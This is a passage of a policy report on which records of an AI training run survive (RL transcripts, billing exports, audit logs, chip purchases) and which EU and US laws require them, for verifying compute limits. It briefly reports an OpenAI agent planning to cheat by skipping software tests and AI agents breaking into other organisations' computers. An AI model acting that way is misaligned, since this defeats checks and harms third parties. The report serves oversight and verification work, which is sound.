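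These transcripts are the training data for reinforcement learning. In the earlier stage, the model learns from a fixed body of text, which an inspector can load again. During reinforcement learning, the model generates much of the data itself, and the model changes with every update. An inspector without the transcripts would have to generate new ones from the right version of the model, and these would normally differ from the originals because the model's output is partly random. To repeat an update accurately, an inspector therefore needs the original transcripts and their scores.

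Training transcripts can also fill more space than the other logs. According to one edition of the Weights & Biases pricing page, the average trace, a record of what a language-model application received and produced, is about 0.22 megabytes. Ten million training transcripts of that size would fill 2.2 terabytes, nearly 200 times the space of the example run's metrics. A hundred million would fill 22 terabytes, more than one full checkpoint. Transcripts could be much larger than the average trace for long tasks and much smaller for short mathematics problems.

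A developer could afford to store 2.2 terabytes of transcripts, but perhaps not to send them all to a tracker. Weights & Biases charges Pro customers $0.10 per megabyte to take in traces, or about $220,000 for this amount, while its ordinary storage would cost $66 a month. The Pro plan is for companies with fewer than 50 employees, and larger customers can negotiate discounts, but the price difference still gives developers a reason to send the tracker only average scores and a sample of transcripts. An inspector who obtained a complete copy of the tracker's data could therefore still lack most of the transcripts.

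Transcripts may be especially useful for distinguishing training from serving customers. A model spends much of a reinforcement-learning run generating text, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers, so chip readings from those periods could look like customer use. Transcripts of scored attempts at the same tasks, with a series of checkpoints made from them, would be strong evidence of training.

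*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep AI agents' activity logs and give them to investigators on request. The proposal concerns agents already in use, which can cause harm by, for example, making unauthorised purchases. But the logs contain the same kinds of material as many training transcripts, including the model's written reasoning. The paper cites a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. Developers have a similar reason to read training transcripts, since a model that earns high scores by cheating will learn to cheat more. But reading a sample soon after training may be enough to detect cheating, so developers may not need to keep the full set for this purpose.

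### Open projects and closed laboratories

Open projects give the best public view of a full training record. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 along with the training data, the code and checkpoints from each stage of development. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, plans and logs its experiments in public, including ones that fail. Outsiders can use such releases to examine how a model changed during training or, if they have enough chips, to repeat part of the work.

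The experiment tracker Weights & Biases hides the commit identifier and starting command from outside visitors to a public project, so they can see the loss curve but have to look elsewhere for the code that produced it. Its shared cloud also keeps no audit log for public projects, which makes it harder to tell whether someone deleted an unsuccessful run before outsiders saw it.

These projects publish records to help other researchers build on their models. Researchers have little use for electricity readings or scheduler records, so open releases show more about what training software can record than about what a data center keeps. They are also weak evidence about commercial developers, whose competitors could learn a great deal about how to copy a model from its configuration file and data list.

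The public does not know how long closed laboratories keep their training logs, old checkpoints and reinforcement-learning transcripts, or whether they delete parts of them. Their engineers almost certainly log the loss and save checkpoints, because a large run would be unmanageable otherwise. OpenAI used Neptune's tracker before buying the company, and Neptune's announcement quotes a plan to integrate its tools "deep into our training stack". This is good evidence that OpenAI logs its training in detail.

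Large developers can also lose records by accident. In February 2026, OpenAI found that some audit-log entries for its customers' accounts were missing, including records of access keys being created and deleted. Microsoft's Azure cloud had no detailed history of the database, and OpenAI's own copies did not include every past change, so engineers could rebuild only part of the log from other data. The missing entries were unrelated to training, but training logs also depend on databases and backups, and a developer that discovered a similar gap a year after a run might have even less data to rebuild them from.

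## What do bills, purchases and cloud audit logs show?

A developer that rents its chips can delete its training logs, but the cloud provider still has a record of charging for the hardware. The bill should be fairly accurate about how much hardware the customer paid for, because both sides have money at stake, but it does not show which model the hardware was used for. A developer that owns its chips gets no cloud bill for them, so an inspector would check its purchase and equipment records.

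### From a running server to a line on a bill

When a cloud customer starts a server, the provider's metering software records the server's type and how long it exists. The provider multiplies that time by a price, applies any discount and adds the charge to the month's invoice. Customers who want more detail than the invoice can set up a billing export, a file or database table that lists the individual charges. Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export* and AWS's *Line item details* describe two such exports.

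| Detail | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Billing account and project | Account that used the resource |
| Resource type | Service and description of the resource | Product and usage type |
| Quantity | Amount and unit | Amount |
| Time | Start and end of an hourly window | Start and end of the period |
| Place | Country, region and zone, where they apply | Zone, with the region often coded into the usage type |
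| Individual server | Name and unique identifier | Identifier, if the customer asks for it |

If the example run took place on Google Cloud and each server produced one line an hour, the export would contain 2.7 million lines. AWS customers can choose hourly, daily or monthly lines, according to AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0*. A monthly export without server identifiers could reduce the same run to three lines.

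Customers choose some of the names that appear on their bills. On Google's Kubernetes service, the bill also lists the name of each workload if the customer turns on cost allocation. A workload's name could therefore remain on a bill long after Kubernetes has deleted its events.

Providers sometimes correct a bill later. Google can cancel all the usage and cost on a line, with or without adding a corrected line, and AWS may update a finished report to add a refund or credit. If a correction removed thousands of GPU-hours, an inspector would need to ask why. Google labels the credits it issues when it fails to meet its promised level of service, so such a credit for March 6 might support the scheduler's record that server gpu0417 failed that day.

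### What $43 million of invoices proves

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the example run's 21.6 million GPU-hours would cost $43.2 million. The provider charges for a server while it is running, even if its GPUs are idle. If the engineers left the servers on between jobs, the bill for the run's first two weeks would cover 3.385 million GPU-hours, while the scheduler's entries add up to 3.36 million. The difference of 25,000 GPU-hours, or $50,000, matches the two and a half hours of interruptions. A much larger difference would mean that GPUs had been idle or that someone had used them outside the scheduler.

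The invoices prove that the customer paid for capacity. The provider and the customer both record the sale, and their banks record the payment, so hiding the purchase would normally require several organisations to alter their records. But invoices, like scheduler records, do not show what the customer ran.

Spending is also a poor measure of GPU-hours. The same $43.2 million would buy only 14.4 million GPU-hours at $3 each, and large customers negotiate their own prices. Google treats promotional credits as payment, so a developer with enough of them could use a large cluster and pay almost nothing. An inspector should therefore use the quantities in the export rather than the totals on the invoices.

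Those quantities, like the scheduler's GPU-hours, give an upper bound on the arithmetic performed. The bound from the bill also covers programs that an administrator ran on the rented servers without submitting a job, but not work on servers rented through another account or from another provider. Google's export identifies a reseller's customer by a subaccount, so an inspector might also need the reseller's records to identify the customer. Heim and colleagues recommended combining reports across providers so that developers could not avoid a rule by splitting their work among several.

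### How long customers can see the detail

AWS (2023) announced that Cost Explorer, its tool for viewing past costs, would show 14 months of daily data by default. Customers could also turn on 38 months of monthly data and 14 days of daily data for individual resources. The company's European Sovereign Cloud has the same limits, according to AWS's *Multi-year data at monthly granularity* and *Configuring multi-year and granular data*. The second document adds that hourly data is also limited to 14 days.

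With these limits, the last hourly figures for the example run would disappear from Cost Explorer in mid-June 2026. An inspector who arrived on December 1 could still see daily totals for the whole run. Those would start to disappear around May 2027. Monthly totals would last into 2029 if the customer had turned them on.

To keep the finer detail, a customer has to export it before it disappears. If the export is incomplete, AWS may be able to supply the missing data. AWS's *Troubleshooting Cost and Usage Reports*, in the edition for its Chinese regions, tells customers to ask the support team to refill past cost data. AWS cannot reproduce the data under an old organisational structure if the customer has since changed it, for example by choosing a different management account. According to AWS's *Backfill cost allocation tags*, customers can also refill the tags they use to assign costs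 to teams, but only if the tag was on the resource at the time, so an operator could not use this feature to disguise past server use with a new label.

According to Google Cloud's *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery*, a new export goes back at most to the start of the previous month. If an administrator first enabled the export on June 10, 2026, its records would begin on May 1 and miss the first two months of the example run. If the customer had chosen to store the export in a single region, its records would begin on June 10 and miss the whole run.

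Google cannot restore rows that a customer deletes from an export. A newer version of the export, still in preview, puts the data in a Google-provided database that customers cannot edit, but Google deletes the rows after two years. Customers who want a longer history have to copy the rows elsewhere. The provider's own billing records may last much longer, because tax and accounting laws require companies to keep many financial records for years.

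### Reserved clusters and company-owned clusters

A developer that needs 10,000 GPUs for months would probably reserve them under a contract rather than rent them by the hour, since a provider may not have that many free at short notice. The developer then pays for the GPUs whether or not it uses them. If it reserved the example cluster for a year at $2 per GPU-hour, it would pay about $175 million, or $14.6 million a month. The invoices would be the same in February, before the run, as in April, during it. The year's invoices would cover 87.6 million GPU-hours, so an upper bound on the arithmetic calculated from them would be four times as high as one calculated from the run alone.

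A detailed export may still show when the customer used a reservation. AWS lists reservation fees separately from usage, and some subscription charges have a usage amount of zero. When a reservation covers a server's use, the server's line has a rate of zero. An inspector who looked only at lines with a cost would see the fee and miss the use. A private contract for a whole cluster may produce only a fixed monthly charge, with no usage lines.

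A company that owns its cluster may have only internal cost allocation, in which the finance department divides the cost of chips, electricity and staff among teams. If the department bases this division on each team's GPU-hours in the scheduler, agreement between the accounts and the scheduler's records would prove little, because one came from the other. The accounts could still be useful if they outlasted the scheduler's records. For example, a charge to the research team for 7.2 million GPU-hours in April might remain in a spreadsheet after Slurm had purged the jobs.

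A company with a single AI team may have no reason to allocate costs internally. Heim and colleagues argued that AI companies should not be able to escape oversight by classifying their computing as internal. Applying that principle would mean asking some companies to create records they do not need for business.

### What cloud audit logs record

Cloud audit logs show who started a server, changed a permission or opened a file, and usually the network address the request came from. Ansari (2026) reviewed vendors' documentation in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models after training, and reported that Google's administrative-activity logs are always on, while customers have to enable data-access logs. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* confirms this, except that data-access logs are on by default for BigQuery, Google's database service.

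The table adds the retention periods from Google Cloud and from AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, which describes Amazon's equivalent.

| Log | On by default? | Default retention |
|---|---|---|
| Google, administrative activity | Yes, and customers cannot turn it off | 400 days, fixed |
| Google, data access | Only for BigQuery | 30 days, adjustable |
| AWS, management events | Yes | 90 days |
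| AWS, data events | No, customers must set up a separate record | Depends on the setup |

If an engineer created the example run's servers on Google Cloud on March 2, 2026, the log entries for their creation would last until April 6, 2027. On AWS, the same entries would stay in the event history only until May 31, 2026, the day the run ended. If the engineer deleted the servers that day, the entries for the deletion would last until August 29. An inspector who arrived in December would find neither set of entries on AWS unless the customer had set up a longer record. AWS's *Create an event data store for CloudTrail events with the console* describes a paid store that can keep events for up to about ten years.

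Customers cannot edit AWS's event history or delete the Google storage that holds administrative logs, so while the entries last, they are harder to falsify than most records a developer keeps. AWS limits each search of the event history to one account and one region, so an inspector who did not know about a second account would not find its servers this way.

An audit log may also attribute an action to a program rather than a person. If cluster-management software created all 1,250 servers, the log would show the software's account, and the inspector would need other records to find out who started the software.

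Audit logs can miss a training run if the servers already existed. Suppose the developer created its servers in January and used Slurm to start a run on them on March 2. Slurm would start the programs without requesting anything new from the cloud provider, so the audit log might contain no entry for that day.

Data-access logs would be more useful for checkpoints. If the customer had enabled them for its checkpoint storage, they should record a deletion that bypassed the experiment tracker, but Google keeps the entry for only 30 days by default. Deleting billing rows from a BigQuery export should also leave an entry for 30 days, with no extra setup, although Google hides the user's identity in some BigQuery entries.

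### Counting the chips a company owns

Buying chips creates records at several stages. The purchase order gives the model, quantity and price. The supplier sends an invoice, the shipping company records the delivery, and warehouse staff check and record what arrived. The buyer then adds the equipment to its asset register, a list of what it owns, often with each item's serial number, location and the date it entered service. Maintenance contracts list the equipment they cover, and repair records may give the serial numbers of failed and replacement parts.

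An inspector can use these records to learn how many chips a company had and sometimes where they were. A company with 10,000 GPUs could use them for at most 21.6 million GPU-hours in 90 days, even if it bypassed its scheduler and deleted all its telemetry. This limit excludes chips that the company rented or bought through an undisclosed subsidiary.

Suppose the supplier's records show that it delivered 1,300 servers, but the asset register lists only 1,250. The company has papers showing that it sold 30 of the missing servers, but it cannot account for the other 20. Those 20 servers hold 160 GPUs and could provide at most about 346,000 GPU-hours in 90 days, or 1.6 per cent of the example run. The company would still need to explain the discrepancy, but 20 servers could not have done a run of that size. If 400 servers were unaccounted for, they could have done about a third of it.

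These counts can be wrong for ordinary reasons. If a supplier replaces a faulty server under warranty, deliveries rise while the number in use stays the same. New equipment can remain in boxes for weeks after it is added to the register. An accountant may record a whole cluster as one asset with one price, which is enough to calculate depreciation but not to find a particular chip. If the company leases its servers, they may be in the leasing company's register instead.

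The supplier's copies are especially useful because the data center's operator does not control them. An inspector could compare the supplier's serial numbers with the asset register and then with the chips in the building. The chips may still be there a year later, even if the telemetry has been deleted. Export-control rules also give some sellers a legal reason to keep records of where their chips went.

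### Cloud providers as record keepers, in 2024 and since

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The providers would keep records to show governments how computing was being used, to connect accounts to real people and companies, and to help investigators after an incident. Regulators could get high-level usage figures on request, while more detailed records would stay confidential unless an investigation or court case required them.

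In 2024, the customer details that providers collected included identity documents and tax numbers. A customer could still use another company to hide its identity, so the study suggested that providers adopt the stricter checks banks use for high-risk clients, which can include commissioning reports on who ultimately owns a business.

The study also suggested finding customers who might be training large models by looking for requests for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network. In 2024, such requests were unusual enough that a customer who made one was much more likely to be doing large-scale training. That number of chips is less distinctive now that the Abilene campus alone has the computing power of about a million H100s.

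The study's main example of governments beginning to require providers to keep records was US Executive Order 14110, which Ansari lists as revoked. Providers still have commercial reasons to keep records.

Providers' records of how customers use finished models could help an inspector check a developer's claim that its GPUs were serving customers. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all measure the text that a model processes and produces for each request, and use these measurements for billing. A developer that claimed its 10,000 GPUs were used all spring to answer customers' questions should have similar measurements and matching income. Their absence would weaken the claim but not disprove it, because the developer's own staff could have used the model without paying.

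## Which laws already require some of these records to be kept?

Tax and accounting laws require companies to keep the invoices for a training run, often for years. Rules about the run's technical records are newer and narrower. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to keep these records, because developers must document how much computing and energy a model's training used. But a developer can comply by writing a summary, and the rule doesn't stop it from deleting the underlying logs.

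### Tax, trade and electricity rules

US tax law requires businesses to keep the records that support their tax returns for as long as the tax authorities may need them. Germany and China set minimum periods, in years, for different kinds of accounting record. These rules apply to companies whatever they use their chips for. If the developer of the example run rented its cluster for $43.2 million, both it and the cloud provider would have to keep records of the transaction. A developer that bought its chips would have to keep the purchase records, probably for longer, because companies normally spread the cost of equipment over several years of tax returns.

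Tax rules may not require a company to keep the hourly usage lines in a cloud billing export, because an invoice with a fixed monthly charge may be enough to justify a deduction.

US export-control rules require companies that ship controlled chips abroad to keep documents such as orders, contracts and shipping records for a set period. An inspector could use these to trace a chip to a foreign buyer.

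Electricity rules cover total use. In the EU, operators of larger data centers must report their energy use and efficiency to a European database once a year. If the 20-megawatt site described earlier were in the EU, its other equipment, drawing a steady 5 megawatts, would use 44 gigawatt-hours a year, and the example run would raise the total to 74. An inspector could see that 2026 was unusual, but not in which months the extra electricity was used. On a campus that averaged 400 megawatts, the run would add less than 1 per cent to the annual figure.

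A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, requires some very large electricity users to disclose their backup generators when they connect to the grid. An inspector could use the list of generators to work out which extra meters to ask about, but the list doesn't include how much power they produced over time.

### What the AI Act makes developers write down

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document it. The provider is the company, based anywhere in the world, that develops a model capable of many kinds of task and puts it on the EU market. An annex to the Act lists the required contents, including the computing used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

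Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The example run could have used up to 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would pass the threshold if its chips' tensor activity averaged about 13 per cent. At the 40 per cent assumed earlier, it would have used about three times the threshold amount.

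Most large developers comply through a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which includes a form that signatories can fill in. The table compares some of the form's entries with the records a training run produces.

| Subject | What the developer enters | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | A description of the main stages and methods, about 400 words | Configuration files, code, loss curves |
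| Design decisions | How and why it made the main choices, about 200 words | Internal discussions and abandoned attempts |
| Training energy | One figure in megawatt-hours | The meter or chip readings |
| Model size | The number of parameters, to two significant figures | Checkpoints |
| Authenticity | Evidence such as a secure hash, where available | The model itself |

A secure hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. If the developer distributed its model's files and entered their hash on the form, an inspector could later check whether a saved copy was the documented model. A match would connect the documentation to one of the run's outputs, but not to the jobs or chips that produced it.

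The energy entry for the example run would be about 3.0 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours if the developer included cooling, or about 1.6 × 10⁴ if it counted only the GPUs, using the 60 per cent share of server power cited earlier. The developer also has to describe its method in about 100 words, so an inspector could probably tell which figure it had used, but could not check the arithmetic without the readings.

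A developer may enter "N/A" if it cannot estimate the energy because a cloud or hardware company has not supplied critical information, but it must then name the type of information it lacks. This exception should rarely apply to a run as large as the example, because the code also allows an estimate based on the computing used, and a developer that paid for 21.6 million GPU-hours could almost certainly make one.

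If the run took place at Abilene, OpenAI, as the model's provider, would have to document it. Oracle, Crusoe and AEP Texas would also hold records of the run, but the documentation rules for model providers would not require them to keep those records.

Developers can even calculate the computing figure without using the data center's records. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published, describes two approaches. A hardware-based estimate resembles the telemetry calculation described earlier. A parameter-based estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a common type of language model, the second calculation is roughly:

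**training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens of training data**

A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 5.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), would need about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the telemetry-based estimate for the example run. Its developer could therefore report an accurate total from these two numbers, even after deleting every scheduler row and chip reading. According to the collection, estimates are harder for models with complex designs, and verifying both declared and undeclared runs is a separate challenge.

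### Ten years from release

Signatories to the code must update their documentation when the facts change and keep the earlier versions until 10 years after the model goes on the market. If the example run's developer released its model on September 1, 2026, and corrected the computing figure in 2028, it would have to keep both versions until September 1, 2036. The European Commission normally receives only the latest version when it requests documentation, so an official who suspected a change would need to ask for the older ones.

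The code also commits signatories to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations". A second copy would give more protection against deliberate changes. Article 54 of the Act requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the documentation for the same ten years. Any errors in the version the developer supplied would also be in the copy, but the developer could not quietly change that copy later.

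A separate chapter of the code covers safety at the companies with the most capable models. These companies must keep detailed records of their safety and risk-management work for at least ten years and reports on serious incidents for at least five, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The records could include test results that a developer might otherwise discard after a run. Unlike job records and power readings, they would help an inspector establish what a model could do and when the developer knew it.

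The code's main weakness for checking a limit on training is that signatories only need to have the documentation ready when they place a model on the market. A developer that trained a prohibited model in secret would probably not release it, so the ten-year retention period would never begin.

Providers also have an earlier duty to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to a Commission Q&A. A notification would leave a dated record outside the developer's control while the run was still under way. But a developer that intended to break a limit would have an obvious reason not to send one.

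### The Act's rule on raw logs

The AI Act's duty to keep raw, automatically generated logs applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in policing or hiring, rather than to training. These systems must be able to record events throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, unless other laws, particularly on personal data, set a different period.

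For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the log must contain:

- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked the input
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

All of this comes from a finished system in use. The model's training run may have ended a year earlier on different machines, and the training cluster's job scheduler is not part of that system.

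The rule is not yet in effect either. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Even if the rule were extended to training clusters, its six-month minimum would mean the developer could delete the example run's March 2 logs on September 2, 2026, and the last day's logs at the end of November. An inspector who arrived on December 1 might find no logs from the run.

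### The Commission's power to demand records

The EU does not require developers to keep training logs, but it can ask for those that exist. The Commission may request a model provider's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline, and the provider must then supply the information. If the Commission doubted a developer's computing figure, it could plausibly ask for the scheduler records or telemetry behind it.

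The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this is close to a first-hand account. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, which is probably wrong because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

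According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Commission's AI Office. Borak separates the two less clearly, describing requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety and security as well as training. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports Mondaq's version by distinguishing the security questions from a large batch about copyright.

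Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores a request about a model, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. According to Mondaq, replies are optional for simple requests about AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models, but Article 91, which covers the models themselves, makes no such exception.

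The Commission did not name the recipients in August. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office had asked for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents over the summer in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Without a legal power to demand more, even cooperative companies would decide for themselves how much to disclose.

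Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on October 11 that the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Receiving a request does not imply that a company broke the law.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny. How far the Act applies inside a company also matters for training runs whose models are never released. Ansari cites Pistillo's conclusion that the Act applies to AI systems used only inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in detail how to apply these obligations in practice. A developer whose model is used only by its own staff could therefore dispute a request that a developer selling its model in Europe would have to answer.

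### A power to demand is not a duty to keep

If the Commission had asked on August 24 for the records behind the example run's computing figure, the chip readings would already have been gone, because Prometheus' default setting would have deleted them by June 18. The developer could truthfully reply that it no longer had them, and Article 91 would not make their routine deletion an offence. Deleting them after receiving the request would be much riskier, because the developer would have chosen to make its reply incomplete.

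The procedural rules do not fill this gap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect on August 10, two weeks before the requests, and sets out how officials can evaluate a model and fine its provider. Officials conducting an evaluation may obtain access to the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access the provider's own employees have. These powers concern the model as it exists at the time of the evaluation. The regulation does not require the provider to preserve the history of the cluster that trained the model.

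Under one provision, the Commission may require a provider to turn off logging that would track the officials' access to the model. This prevents the provider from watching the evaluators at work, but it could leave a gap in the audit log. A later inspector who found the gap would need to know that the Commission had required the logging to be turned off.

The time limits for fines are far longer than the retention periods for most technical records. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information, among other steps, restarts the five years, up to a normal maximum of ten. If a developer gave a misleading answer on September 15, 2026, the Commission could fine it until September 2031. If officials sent another request about the answer in 2030, they would have until 2035. At any time in those nine years, the developer might have deleted the logs that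 would prove the answer wrong, without breaking a retention rule.

The AI Office can also inspect a provider's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq, but only for AI systems under its exclusive authority, such as products that a developer builds on its own model. Mondaq does not list this power among those over the models themselves, so an official who wanted to look through a training cluster's job database would probably have to rely on an information request or an evaluation.

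### US proposals and state laws

The United States came close to a reporting system for training runs. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, introduced reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Heim and colleagues, it also called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. Their study recommended that providers also record domestic customers who used computing on that scale, since the scheme covered only foreign ones.

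The US threshold was ten times the EU's. The example run could not have exceeded it even if every chip had worked at its peak rate throughout, so the run alone would not have required a report. In the EU, the same run would probably put its model in the most heavily regulated group.

The US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the order in 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposal on identifying foreign customers kept part of its legal basis because it also relied on a 2021 order. If the rules had taken effect, the government would have held dated reports of the largest training runs, though not logs, and developers could not have altered those reports afterward.

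States have since passed laws with a different purpose. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety plans and incidents. The documents these laws require describe how a company tests and protects its models, so a developer could comply fully even if its monitoring software deleted GPU readings every 15 days.

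### Money, summaries and raw data

The table sorts the duties by what a company has to preserve.

| Duty | Who must comply | What it preserves | Minimum period | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and accounting laws | Businesses generally | Original financial records | Varies by country and record | In force |
| US export controls | Companies in the export trade | Original transaction records | Set by the export rules | In force |
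| EU data-center reporting | Operators of larger sites | Annual energy totals | Reported every year | In force |
| AI Act documentation, under the code | Model providers that sign | Summary of training | 10 years from release | In force; signing is voluntary |
| Safety records, under the code | Signatories with the most capable models | Safety and risk records | 10 years, or 5 for incidents | In force; signing is voluntary |
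| AI Act high-risk logs | Providers of high-risk systems | Raw logs of use | 6 months | Applies from December 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers and cloud providers | Reports of large runs | None took effect | Revoked |

Most of these rules cover financial records or summaries. The only rule aimed at raw machine logs has the shortest fixed retention period, does not apply yet, and covers the use of AI systems rather than their training.

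This division has some exceptions. Accounting law may incidentally preserve operational data if a company needs the hourly lines of a cloud bill to justify what it paid. The code's safety records must be detailed, so they may include complete test results as well as summaries. Electricity suppliers must also keep raw data where local market rules require them to retain interval meter readings.

None of these exceptions covers the records that would best show how a training run used its chips. A developer could keep every invoice, file accurate documentation with the Commission and answer every information request honestly, and still have no scheduler records, chip telemetry or intermediate checkpoints from a run that ended six months earlier.

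## What could an inspector reconstruct from these records later?

An inspector may be able to estimate how much arithmetic a training run involved from only a few surviving records. The inspector can start from chip time or electricity, whichever record lasted longer, but also needs a figure for the chips' utilisation. To find out what the chips were working on, the inspector needs records from several layers and must show that those records describe the same servers at the same times.

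### From chip time and electricity to operations

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a formula for estimating training compute from hardware use. With time in GPU-hours, it is:

**training FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation**

The example run used 21.6 million GPU-hours. At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per GPU and 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the earlier estimate from tensor activity. The GPU-hours come from the scheduler or the cloud bill, and the chip model and number format determine the peak, so most of the uncertainty is in the utilisation. If utilisation were actually 30 per cent, the total would be a quarter lower.

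Utilisation is hard to guess without readings from the chips. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, hardware and software, although training commonly reaches about half of the peak rate.

If no record of GPU-hours survives, the inspector can estimate them by dividing the metered electricity use by the power per GPU. Any error in the assumed power then adds to the error in utilisation. At the 1.4 kilowatts per GPU assumed earlier, the example run used about 30 gigawatt-hours. The table shows the estimates an inspector could reach from that total.

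| Assumed power per GPU | Implied GPU-hours | FLOP at 30% utilisation | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 kW | 25.2 million | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.4 kW | 21.6 million | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.6 kW | 18.9 million | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

The highest of the nine estimates is more than twice the lowest, but all nine are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and below a limit of 5 × 10²⁵. This rough method could therefore be good enough to check the run against either figure, but it would not show whether the run had broken a limit of 3 × 10²⁵.

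More precise power readings would not remove the uncertainty about how many operations a chip performed. Baker and colleagues explain that chips also use power to move data and lose some through leakage, so the same reading might correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chip was training a model or running a finished one.

The total can also double or halve depending on how an operation is defined. Chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the methods behind its database of AI models, counts this as two FLOP, to match how manufacturers usually report chip performance. A developer that counted it as one would declare half as many FLOP for the same run.

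### Work that the chips do twice

In the forward pass, a training program produces intermediate results that it needs again in the backward pass. Storing all of them can fill the chips' memory, so engineers often have the program discard some and recalculate them later, which is called recomputation. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, therefore distinguishes model FLOP utilisation, which counts only the operations that the model's design requires, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which counts everything the chip executes, including recomputation.

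*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The figures are illustrative, and the 50% gap is larger than the usual kind of recomputation would explain. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass once would raise the total by about a third.

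Tensor-activity readings include the repeated work. If the example run repeated every forward pass, only three-quarters of the measured 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.3 × 10²⁵, would count as model FLOP. The developer could honestly declare the lower figure while an inspector calculated the higher one. If the limit were 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compliance would depend on which total the agreement counted. The configuration file normally shows whether recomputation was on, so a developer that had kept the file could explain the difference.

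A dishonest developer could claim the same recomputation without doing it and use the spare 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train another model. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could cap the ratio of hardware operations to model operations. With a cap of 1.33, a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP would account for at most 1.33 × 10²⁵, and the developer in Scher and Thiergart's example would have to explain the remaining 0.17 × 10²⁵.

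Recomputation also complicates compute accounting. In this method, an operator lists what its chips did, lets inspectors verify the entries, and shows that too little chip time is left over for a violation. Baker and colleagues propose counting only the chip time that an efficient developer would have needed for each verified run. If the example run's developer proves that the model required 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the inspector treats 50 per cent as efficient, the run should have taken 17.3 million GPU-hours, which leaves 4.3 million unexplained. The developer may be honest and have run its chips at 40 per cent. But even at 50 per cent, the unexplained hours would allow only about 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, too little for a second run above the EU threshold.

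### A check on a real run

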